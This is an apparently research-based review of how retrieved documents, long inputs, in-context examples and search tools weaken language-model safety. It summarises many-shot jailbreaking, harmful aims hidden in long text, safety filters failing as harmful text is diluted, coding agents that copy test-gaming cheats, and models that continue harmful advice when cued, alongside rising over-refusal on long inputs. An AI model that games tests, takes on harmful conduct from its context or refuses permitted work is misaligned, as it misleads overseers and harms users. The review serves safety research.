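Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) had already tried cleaning the document collection to reduce social bias. In *No Free Lunch*, they varied the share of biased samples from 0% to 100% and tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fairness generally fell as the share rose, and a 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. Removing biased samples about only the best-known categories did not fully protect answers about those categories. GPT-4o's answers about race, for example, became less fair when the collection contained biased samples about nationality.

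Removing every biased sample from the collection did not solve the problem either. All four models still predicted students' reading scores less fairly than they did without retrieval. On BBQ, the bias benchmark that Yu and colleagues later adapted, the GPT models chose "unknown" less often and biased answers more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that retrieved information made the models more confident.

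The clean collection's BBQ documents suggest another explanation. They were solved questions from the same benchmark, each with enough detail to settle the answer. Many of the test questions lacked that detail, so the right answer was "unknown". Although the documents contained no stereotypes, a model that had just read several of them may have followed their example and given a definite answer.

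Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, extended this work to English, Japanese and Chinese. They varied how much stereotyped content the documents contained and found that models often amplified the stereotypes, even when the models had little bias of their own.

### How often retrievers return harmful passages

If documents with harmful answers are the most dangerous, a system's risk depends heavily on how often its retriever returns them. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) added 520 harmful passages to a collection of Wikipedia text, one for each harmful request in their test. Five of the six retrievers ranked a harmful passage first for more than 90% of the requests. The sixth, an older system called DPR, did so for 43%. The five ranked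 the passage written for that particular request first between 49% and 61% of the time, and DPR did so 16% of the time. When Llama-3-8B received ten retrieved passages, 67% of its answers were harmful.

These rates are high partly because the collection held a matching passage for every request. The retrievers may also have favored the passages because a language model wrote them. In An and colleagues' ordinary Wikipedia collection, only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. If that share rose to 50% and the other rates stayed the same, Llama-3-8B's overall unsafe rate would rise from 9.2% to 19.7%. The retrievers filtered out little harmful material, so the risk depends mainly on what the collection contains.

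### What these designs can test

These experiments are best suited to testing the first of the three claims in the neutral-channel assumption, that harmless documents should not raise harmful output. The most useful comparison is between on-topic and random articles, because the instruction is the same for both. But a random article gives the model an easy reason to stop, which weakens this comparison. Qwen's result is stronger evidence against the claim because its harm rate with on-topic articles was also higher than with no documents.

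These experiments are a weaker test of the second claim, that length alone should not change refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from the random articles that long context alone does not make models unsafe, but those articles could be short. In the one example they print in full, the random articles total about 8,300 characters, compared with 33,900 for the on-topic ones, and one has only 32 characters. Zhao and colleagues controlled length more carefully, but they added only as much text as the agent's notes had taken up, and the agent retrieved only three notes at a time.

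None of these studies tests the third claim, that the form of the text should not matter. Testing it would require giving a model the same content in two forms, such as a worked example and a plain description. The solved questions in the bias experiments and the agents' notes both resemble examples to imitate, but neither study also presented the same information as ordinary reference text.

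## Benchmarks of safety on long inputs

Many models now accept a million tokens or more, far more than a few retrieved articles contain. Several benchmarks have measured safety on inputs from a few hundred words to 200,000 tokens. Their results are hard to compare, partly because their definitions of safety differ.

### Long and short scores on LongSafety

LongSafetyBench, which Huang and colleagues published alongside their training data, has about 1,000 multiple-choice items averaging 41,900 tokens. The options typically represent four behaviors: misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, noticing the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely. The benchmark can therefore score whether a model notices danger separately from whether it responds safely.

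The other benchmark, *LongSafety: Evaluating Long-Context Safety of Large Language Models* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), requires written answers. Its 1,543 cases average 5,424 words and cover seven kinds of harm and six kinds of long-text tasks. Several models worked together to judge the answers. Most of the 16 models tested were safe in fewer than 55% of cases. GPT-4o was safe in 40.4%, compared with 73.7% on the short version of the test.

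That 33-point drop overstates the effect of long text, because the two tests have different scoring rules. Each long case goes to the model twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and counts as safe only if both answers are safe. The short test has one answer. If long text had no effect at all, and the two answers were independent, GPT-4o's long score would be:

0.737 × 0.737 ≈ 0.54

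If the two answers are independent, the scoring rule accounts for 19 of the 33 points. It probably accounts for less, because both answers come from the same request, and a model that handles one safely will tend to handle the other safely too.

Requiring safe answers in both orderings can't account for the whole drop. If 26.3% of answers were unsafe in each ordering, as in the short test, and no case failed in both, 52.6% of cases would fail and 47.4% would count as safe. GPT-4o scored 40.4%, so its individual answers did become less safe. The size of the change is uncertain, because that score is compatible with anywhere from 40% to 70% of individual answers in the long test being safe. If failures in the two orderings were independent, the figure would be about 64%.

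The rule also complicates comparisons between models. Lu and colleagues report that a good safety score on short inputs does not reliably predict a good score on long ones. Part of the mismatch could come from models whose answers depend heavily on whether the instruction comes before or after the text, since the rule lowers their scores more than those of consistent models.

### Relevant text and longer text

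Comparing one long input with another should avoid most of this problem. Lu and colleagues found that relevant text produced the least safe answers, while irrelevant and random text gave similar results to each other. A Llama model became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o was already less safe at 500 words and stayed at about that level with longer text.

Having some text to work on seems to have been enough to cause GPT-4o's problem, since five hundred words is about a page and hardly a long context. Similarly, Yu and colleagues' search agents lost most of their safety with the first document. Llama's steady decline looks more like an effect of length, but a longer relevant text also gives a model more material to use. Adding text unrelated to the request would be a cleaner test of the effect of length.

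### Stated and inferred aims

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They placed each of 100 harmful requests from an existing set, word for word, inside unrelated text from books. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. Much of the small decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, whose share fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%. The other fourteen models still averaged 97% with 64,000 tokens.

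These figures count a response as safe unless a judge gave it 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning that it fulfilled the harmful aim. They are not refusal rates, because they also count partly helpful answers and responses from models that overlooked the request as safe. Some models may have overlooked requests fairly often. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B handled 95% of them correctly without book text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. Some of the model's 99% safety score at that length may therefore come from requests it missed.

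In the other conditions, no sentence stated the harmful aim, and the model had to infer it from several pieces of information. Only a little over half of the responses were safe before any book text was added, and a little over two-fifths were safe at both longer settings. Most of the gap between stated and inferred aims therefore existed before any text was added, and length widened it. With longer inputs, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much less safe, GPT-5.2's safety fell comparatively little, and Qwen3-Next-80B became safer.

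Confusion is unlikely to explain failures on this task, at least for the models also tested on a harmless version of it. GPT-OSS-20B pieced together at least 95% of the harmless aims at every input length, while its safety on the harmful ones fell sharply as the inputs grew. It could evidently infer the aims but often didn't refuse the harmful ones.

More reasoning before the answer made responses safer. With 64,000 tokens of input, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely about one time in eight at its lowest reasoning setting and nearly two times in three at its highest. Fu and colleagues also read the reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. In most of its unsafe responses at the lowest setting, the model had pieced together what the text was asking for but hadn't recognized it as harmful. They suggest that working out what a text is asking for and judging whether to help may compete for a limited amount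 of reasoning. This fits the results, but reading a model's reasoning can't establish what caused its answer.

These tests are attacks, because someone arranged the text to hide its aim. Their failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary documents lead to harm. But they show that how safely a model handles plainly worded requests is a poor predictor of how safely it handles long tasks whose purpose becomes clear only gradually.

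### Agents with padded contexts

An agent has to carry out several steps, so it can fail in more ways than a model that answers one question. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out harmful multi-step tasks, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. They chose the easiest version of each task, with a hint and step-by-step instructions, so that lack of ability would be less likely to hide a change in how often the model refused. Then they added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

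The main results use random tokens placed after the task. The table also gives performance on AgentHarm's harmless tasks.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | roughly stable, then rose near its length limit | fell by 10 points |
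| GPT-5 | stayed very high (tested to 150,000 tokens) | stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate falls. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes it as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

By that length, Grok had stopped refusing, but it could also no longer complete harmless tasks, and its score on harmful ones had collapsed. Taken alone, either refusal figure would therefore exaggerate the loss of safety. GPT-4.1-nano's ability to do harmless work halved as its refusals rose eightfold, so the rise is misleading as a sign of greater caution. At 800,000 tokens its refusals fell again, while its performance on the tasks continued to decline.

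DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the most useful evidence because it remained competent. As the input grew to 50,000 tokens, it refused less often and completed more of the harmful tasks, as would be expected from a real loss of safety. But these changes were small, and they reversed as the input approached the model's limit.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. Refusals also rise with input length on questions that have nothing to do with harm. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used questions built on a false assumption, which a model should correct. Claude Haiku declined none of them at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% at its limit of 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% at 512,000. A safety benchmark therefore needs to include harmless requests at the same length and count how many the model refuses.

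The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano's score for completing harmful tasks was highest with fiction in its context, somewhat lower with Wikipedia articles on the type of harm involved, lower still with random tokens, and lowest with a list of other tasks. This differs from LongSafety, where relevant text was the most dangerous. The two results may not conflict, because the agent's score combines willingness with ability, and Hadeliya and colleagues tried to choose relevant articles that wouldn't help with the tasks. The list of other tasks also included harmful ones, so it added harmful content as well as length.

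Agents' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came between the task and the agent's actions. A few refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, and longer padding made these late refusals a larger share of the total, especially for Grok. A late refusal can still stop the most harmful step, but by then the agent may have gathered information or sent something.

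These results come from four models, which Hadeliya and colleagues accessed through outside services that may apply their own safety filters. Random tokens are also unlike the code and tool output that usually fill an agent's context.

### Tool results that add nothing new

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., October 2026) tests newer models in more natural contexts, though its requests combine pictures with text. Eleven models received harmful requests, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered both directly and as an agent that could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture or run code on it. With tools, the rate of failing to refuse rose for all eleven models, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7,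 from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 30.6% to 41.0% for Kimi-K2.6.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is dilution, in which the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what the model has read as tool results accumulate. When given requests that a model had refused without tools, the agent almost always refused again if it made no tool calls, and failures became more common with each additional call. But the agent decides how many calls to make, and one that is going to refuse has little reason to keep zooming in. The additional calls may therefore be a result of its willingness to help rather than the cause.

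Two of their experiments avoid this problem because the researchers made the change themselves. In one, they replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake, so new information from the tool can't be the main cause. The extra material in the context and the act of using a tool remain possible explanations. In the other experiment, they repeated the request and the picture just before the final answer, and failures fell by 7.6%. This supports dilution and matches the better results Hadeliya and colleagues had when the task came after the padding. But a repeated request may also prompt a model to reconsider. Repeating it in a short context would show how much of the gain comes from reconsidering.

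The agent's instructions seem to matter less here than in Yu and colleagues' study, where they could explain part of the results. Across five commercial models, tools raised failures by 3.8 points with minimal prompts and by 4.2 points with longer ones.

### Separating length from dilution

Padding experiments have a built-in limitation. If h is the amount of harmful text in a context and L is the context's total length, the harmful share is:

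s = h / L

Adding harmless text to an input increases its length L and reduces the harmful share s, so if a model becomes less safe, either change could be the cause. Keeping s constant as L grows requires adding harmful text too, which increases the amount of harmful text h, so no experiment can change L while holding both s and h fixed.

The closest attempt tests safety filters rather than models that answer questions. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, gave 15 filters harmful samples at lengths from 256 to about 33,000 words. In one series they surrounded each sample with harmless Wikipedia text. In the other they repeated the sample until it filled the whole input, so the harmful share stayed at 100%. The filters' average detection rate changed as follows:

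| Input | 256 words | About 33,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sample in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Harmful sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Most of the drop in detection appears to come from diluting harmful text with harmless text. Longer inputs still lower detection by about 18 points when they contain no harmless text, and this may understate the effect of length, since repeating a harmful sample gives the filter more chances to detect it. Some of the losses are also malfunctions. At the longest setting, almost 40% of the outputs from the filter WildGuard could not be read as a verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. WildGuard's detection rate in harmless text fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 84% to 69%.

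Answering models appear to suffer less from dilution than filters do. When the harmful part made up less than 0.5% of a prompt, the filters caught about 32% of cases. The stated requests in Fu and colleagues' tests were a far smaller share of 64,000 tokens, yet the models fulfilled only about 5% of them. The two figures measure different things, and the second is lower partly because models overlooked some requests, but the gap is very large. One likely reason is that a filter has to judge everything in its input, while an answering model looks for a request to act on and usually recognizes one that is plainly harmful.

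Lengthening an input with unrelated text has little effect on how most models handle a request that states its harmful aim. Gemini 3 Flash is a clear exception, so length can affect refusal in some models. Length weakens safety more when the model has to infer the aim, and extreme length can make a model too unreliable for its refusals to mean much. These results don't explain why a page of relevant text was enough to make GPT-4o less safe.

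## When the context contains examples of bad behavior

A prompt that lists a few English words with their French translations will usually lead a language model to translate the next word, even without an instruction to translate. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) uses this example to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a behavior from examples in its input. The model's parameters don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context. Developers use in-context learning to show a model the format or tone they want, but it can also lead a model to copy examples in which harmful questions get helpful answers.

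### How the effect grows with the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that large numbers of harmful examples can erode a model's refusals, and that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples. If n is the number of examples and p is the probability the model gives to a harmful reply, the law has this form:

−log p = C × n^(−α) + K

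The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C, α and K are constants fitted to the data for each model and task. For example, if K is zero and α is 0.5, four times as many examples halve the left side, so going from 5 examples to 20 has the same proportional effect as going from 50 to 200. The curve has no point at which safety training suddenly fails.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same relation in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model's written answers changed less smoothly. Four examples generally had little effect, while 48 made the model highly susceptible. In these tests the model always wrote the most probable next token, so a gradual rise in the probability of a harmful reply may not have changed the answer until that reply became more probable than the refusal.

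One explanation treats each example as evidence about which behavior the context calls for. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, assume that a model starts with a prior probability for each behavior and updates it by Bayes' rule as it reads. With only two behaviors, harmful (h) and safe (s), a simplified version is:

odds of h after n examples = (ρₕ / ρₛ) × (Pₕ / Pₛ)ⁿ

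Here ρ is the prior probability of a behavior, and P is the probability of each example under that behavior. If the odds of the harmful behavior start at 1 to 1,000 and each harmful example is ten times as probable under it as under the harmless one, three examples make the odds even.

Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama-3.1-8B with and without its instruction tuning and found that the tuning lowered the prior for harmful behavior but did not reduce how readily the model learned that behavior from examples. On this account, safety training raises the number of examples needed, but enough examples will always overcome it. The account is plausible but unproven. The power law fitted the data from small test models about as well, and Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve itself by training Llama on conversations that contained such examples but ended in a refusal.

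### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In those tests, the examples and the final request were usually of the same kind. Emergent misalignment is a broader failure, in which a model that has picked up one narrow bad behavior also gives bad answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it in fine-tuned models, but Afonin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt can produce it too. They attribute it to a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context made the misalignment stronger.

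Prompts of this kind list pairs of prompts and harmful responses, then leave a space for the next response. The model therefore reads harmful text and is also cued to write more of it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They presented eight pieces of harmful advice on one subject, either risky investing or extreme sports, in two formats. As demonstrations, the pieces were an assistant's answers to users' questions. As documents, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions.

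Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions that were not harmful requests, many on topics such as philosophy or personal wishes. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten different sets of advice on each subject.

| Subject of the advice | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap |
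|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investing | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The gap ranged from 11 to 44 points across the sets. It hardly changed when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or crime. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home after the demonstrations, but after the documents it described feeling isolated as normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

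Two people labeled 320 of these answers without knowing which condition each came from, and found nearly the same gap. A second set of 35 questions, chosen to bring out bad traits, gave gaps of 51 to 68 points across four prompt layouts. With documents, none of the answers were misaligned in seven of the eight combinations of subject and layout, but 11.4% were misaligned in the eighth, where the sports advice was in a plain transcript. The rate of under 1% for documents therefore depends somewhat on the questions and the layout.

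### Which part of the prompt matters

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including the users' questions, the headings and the space at the end. Liu and colleagues presented the same investment advice in eight ways to find out which of these differences mattered.

| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
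| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect once a label presented the pairs as cases or negative examples. Those labeled versions still included the users' questions, so the questions can't explain the main gap either. Instead, a cue to continue the behavior raised the rate, and when the cue was explicit, even documents that had seemed safe raised it.

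To check whether an instruction to continue or a longer prompt would lower the quality of answers regardless of content, Liu and colleagues wrote safe advice on the same subjects, keeping each piece within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart. With harmful advice and the instruction, 54.3% of answers were misaligned for both investing and sports. Harmful advice alone gave 0% for investing and 1.4% for sports, and safe advice gave 0% with or without the instruction. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. A written description of a misaligned character worked about as well as the harmful investment advice, so the content did not have to be examples.

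More examples did not make this kind of misalignment more common. For investing, the rate fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64, as Gemini began to refuse more often. Liu and colleagues used a single series of examples, so the decline could also come from which examples they added or from the length of the prompt. Still, the decline is a reason not to apply the power law to every effect of harmful examples. A long run of reckless advice may make the problem easier for the model to detect, much as harmful passages made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more in Maskey and colleagues' experiment.

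### Past replies and tool results

The role attached to a piece of text might also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that developers train a model to produce text marked as the assistant's, while text marked as a user's or a tool's can contain almost anything. A model might therefore treat an earlier assistant reply as a guide to how it should behave and a tool result as outside information.

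Liu and colleagues tested this with real multi-turn histories. The harmful advice appeared either in the assistant's earlier replies or in tool call results, and the final message either told the model to continue the pattern or didn't. Each cell in the table gives the rate of misaligned answers without that instruction, then with it.

| Model and subject | Assistant replies | Tool results |
|---|---|---|
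| Gemini 3.1 Pro, investing | 4.8% → 52.4% | 0% → 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% → 45.7% | 1.0% → 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, investing | 0% → 35.2% | 0% → 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% → 19.0% | 0% → 1.9% |

Gemini followed the pattern wherever it came from, while Grok followed it when it appeared in what looked like Grok's own earlier replies but almost never when it came from a tool. For example, when asked how society should treat criminals, Grok called for executing all criminals in the first case and declined to continue the pattern in the second. The difference is large but uncertain, because the questions came from only seven groups and the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The Gemini rates are probably too low, because a human rater judged all 11 sampled answers that followed the instruction to be misaligned, while Claude had flagged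 only two.

On the same 35 questions, demonstrations written into a single prompt had produced misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time with Gemini. Without the instruction, the same kind of advice in real earlier turns produced them at most 4.8% of the time. Perhaps a model treats a new user message as a fresh question but treats a list with an empty space at the end as something to complete. If so, a bad reply earlier in an ordinary chat may affect later answers less than the experiments with demonstrations suggest, at least when nobody asks for more like it.

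### The retrieval test and the system message

Liu and colleagues also built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, matched by topic and length, and used a retriever to search it with 24 ordinary questions on each subject. The retriever returned eight documents per question. Harmful documents made up 26% of the results for investing and 46% for sports. Gemini then received the same documents twice, presented once as evidence and once as behavior to follow.

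| Subject | Unsafe answers, documents as evidence | Unsafe answers, documents as behavior to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Investing | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Sports | 2.6% | 54.5% |

These answers were on the same subject as the documents, and the evidence that misalignment spreads to other subjects is weaker. On the 64 general questions, investment documents framed as behavior led to 7 misaligned answers out of 154 coherent ones, not significantly more than with the evidence framing. With sports documents, 11 of the 22 coherent answers were misaligned, but 22 answers are too few to give a reliable rate.

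The low rates with the evidence framing need not conflict with An and colleagues' finding that passages containing harmful answers were the most dangerous. In their study, users asked for harmful content outright, so a model could do harm by passing on what it had read. Here the users wanted sound advice, the collection also offered safe alternatives, and the model had to avoid repeating bad recommendations. The retrieval test is therefore evidence about whether models adopt bad behavior from documents, and offers little evidence about whether they refuse dangerous requests.

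In another test, Liu and colleagues put the instruction to continue the harmful pattern inside the user's message, either plainly or with a false claim of authority. Without a system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. Adding a system message that described the supplied text as untrusted evidence, without changing the user's message, reduced this to 0 of 105 answers in each of the four combinations of attack and subject.

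That is a striking result for a short message. The message changed how the text was described, and it did so from the system role, which models learn to rank above the user role. The experiment can't show which of these mattered more. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the defense might do better.

### Models that showed no effect

In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers with either demonstrations or documents, but each condition had only 32 answers. An effect as large as Grok's 10.9% for investing would probably have shown up, but one as small as Kimi K2.5's 1.6% could easily have been missed. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent advantage for demonstrations, even with 128 examples in some cases. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

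A bad history can still affect these models, however. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already happened. In one, a student had paid for a leaked exam and used it to plan their studying. The model then chose the next action from two safe and two harmful options. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful action. When a sentence added to the system prompt told them to stay consistent with the history, they chose one in 96% and 91% of scenarios, respectively. With the same sentence but a safe history, no model chose harmful actions more than 8% of the time, so the sentence alone does not explain the harmful choices.

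GPT-5.5 did not imitate bad behavior unprompted in either study, but in Rodríguez Salgado's it did so when told to. Some smaller models resisted much better, including Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14%, perhaps because they follow this kind of instruction less reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model most affected in Liu and colleagues' study, chose harmful actions in 76% of scenarios even with neutral instructions, although this fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order. All the choices were hypothetical, and the models ran without reasoning where possible.

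### Bad examples in shared code

A model can imitate bad examples even when they are presented as reference material. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three to ten programs from a teammate's other tasks to use as references. Each program passed a test by interfering with it instead of solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in the same way in 52% of its own programs with three references and 85% with ten. The rate was 69% to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15% to 17% for Claude Opus 5, and less than 1% for GPT-5.5.

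These rates are far above those for documents in Liu and colleagues' main test. A likely reason is that a reference program is the same kind of thing as the program the agent has to write, so using it at all means copying from it. The rates were also high partly because the cheats looked like ordinary testing files. When the cheat was a bare command to quit, which looked out of place, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in less than 20% of its programs. Agents may therefore have copied some cheats because they didn't recognize them.

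In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a programming problem with one faulty test and explicitly told them not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' code. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. GPT-5.6 Terra's rates were 17% and 58%. With three accepted cheats in the record, GPT-4.1's rate rose only to 94% and GPT-5.6 Terra's to 68%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

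Part of this increase may come from added knowledge, because no correct program could pass and the teammate's code showed a method that worked. But the text around the code also mattered. With the code unchanged, GPT-5.6 Luna copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% of the time after Vaid added a line about an audit that had overturned the acceptance. A heading that described the record as purely informational had a much smaller effect, lowering GPT-4.1's rate from 86% to 80%. Labeling text as evidence had worked far better for Liu and colleagues, who put the label in the system message. Vaid's label was inside the record, where it had less authority, and the agents had a practical reason to use the code.

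### Instruction following and the third claim

Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of their results, that the models were just following instructions. A model told to continue a pattern will produce harm if the pattern is harmful but not if it is safe, as in the length-matched test. This explanation also fits Rodríguez Salgado's consistency sentence. It is less convincing for the main comparison, where Gemini wasn't told to imitate anything and the layout alone would have to count as an instruction. It also doesn't explain by itself why Grok followed the consistency sentence after assistant replies but not after tool results. For that, whether a model follows the instruction would have to depend on where it thinks the text came from.

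The third claim in the neutral-channel assumption was that the form in which text arrives should not change a model's conduct. On this evidence, the claim is false for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 show no sign of failure without an explicit instruction. A defender of the claim could rightly object that the experiment changed more than the form, because consulting a text and continuing a behavior are different tasks. This was probably unavoidable. But both versions contained the same harmful advice, and advice about investing supplies no facts for answering someone who is lonely abroad, so the 30-point gap must come from whether the model treated the text as material to consult or as behavior to continue.

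Developers want models to distinguish evidence from examples, and with documents that distinction kept Gemini's answers almost entirely safe. But software can blur the distinction by pasting old transcripts, sample answers and tool results into one block, which may remove the marks that a model like Grok relies on. If the block ends with a space for the next reply, the model may then treat a record of bad answers as a pattern to continue.

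## Search assistants and deep research agents

A search agent's queries, notes and fetched pages all become part of its context for the next step, so an early decision about a harmful request can affect every later step.

### From question to report

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, describe the process as a loop. At step t, the model reads this context:

Cₜ = (I, x, r₁…ₜ₋₁, q₁…ₜ₋₁, D₁…ₜ₋₁)

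I is the agent's instructions, x is the user's request, and r, q and D are the reasoning, queries and documents from earlier steps. The model then writes either another query or its final answer. If it writes a query, the software adds the results to the context and the loop repeats.

A deep research agent runs this loop for much longer and ends with a report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) divides the work into writing queries, searching the web, collecting sources, selecting among them, and writing a long synthesis. Some agents also draw up a plan first and assign one model several roles, such as planner, web explorer and writer. The model could refuse at five points:

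1. When it first reads the request. This is closest to the situation that safety training covers, but the agent's instructions may tell the model to start planning or searching at once.
2. When it splits the request into sub-questions. It can leave out the harmful ones, but a sub-question may look harmless on its own, and a later step may deal only with that sub-question.
3. When it writes a query. It can search for something safer, such as the law on the subject, or simply repeat the harmful request as a query.
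4. When it reads the results. It can stop, but it now has relevant material to work with.
5. When it writes the report. The harmful material is now in one place, but the model's assigned task is to write it up.

### Harmful answers with and without search

Zhan and colleagues compared four set-ups: the model alone, the model with a search that always ran using the user's request as the query, an agent that could choose to search up to three times, and the same agent after training to answer factual questions correctly. All searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of answers to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, that GPT-OSS-20B judged harmful.

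| Model | Alone | Always searches | Agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not tested |

Three of the four models gave more harmful answers as agents, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' results, but the largest model did not. Search made little difference on a third set of prompts, which were adversarial, because the models already gave harmful answers more than half the time without it.

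For the Qwen models, always searching was clearly worse than letting the agent choose whether to search. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that adding documents leads to harmful answers, because an agent with a choice can avoid the documents by not searching. That is plausible, but their study, like Yu and colleagues', did not test the instructions without documents.

Agents gave the fewest harmful answers to plainly worded requests when they didn't search, and the most when at least one of their queries was unsafe. An unsafe query could cause a harmful answer by bringing in dangerous material, or it could be a sign that the model was already going to help. Zhan and colleagues' filters help separate these explanations. In the trained 7B agent, blocking unsafe queries lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents only to 35.2%. The filters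 probably missed some cases, but these small effects suggest that an unsafe query is mostly a sign that the model was already going to help.

### How training for search affects refusal

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many factual questions, searching as it goes, and receives a reward when its final answer is correct, whether or not it behaved safely.

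Zhan and colleagues conclude that such training makes agents more harmful. Their results support this for one training algorithm, PPO, which raised the 7B agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%. With another common algorithm, GRPO, the rate fell to 20.0%, and it also fell on the other two sets of harmful requests. Their GRPO runs used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have preserved the model's refusals.

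Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training models to search damaged their safety behavior in ways that hardly showed in ordinary use. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores were within about a point of the original models' scores on a 100-point scale. The trained Qwen model still tended to redirect such requests, for example by searching for the legal consequences of a crime when a user asked how to commit it.

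Yang and colleagues then made the models begin with a search, before they could refuse. The trained models' scores fell by up to 23.8% for refusal and up to 69.6% for query safety. They tended to continue with several harmful searches, while the original models more often searched for something safer. The trained models also searched for harmful material when the researchers had written a refusal at the start of the response. A written refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped, as Nawal and colleagues also found.

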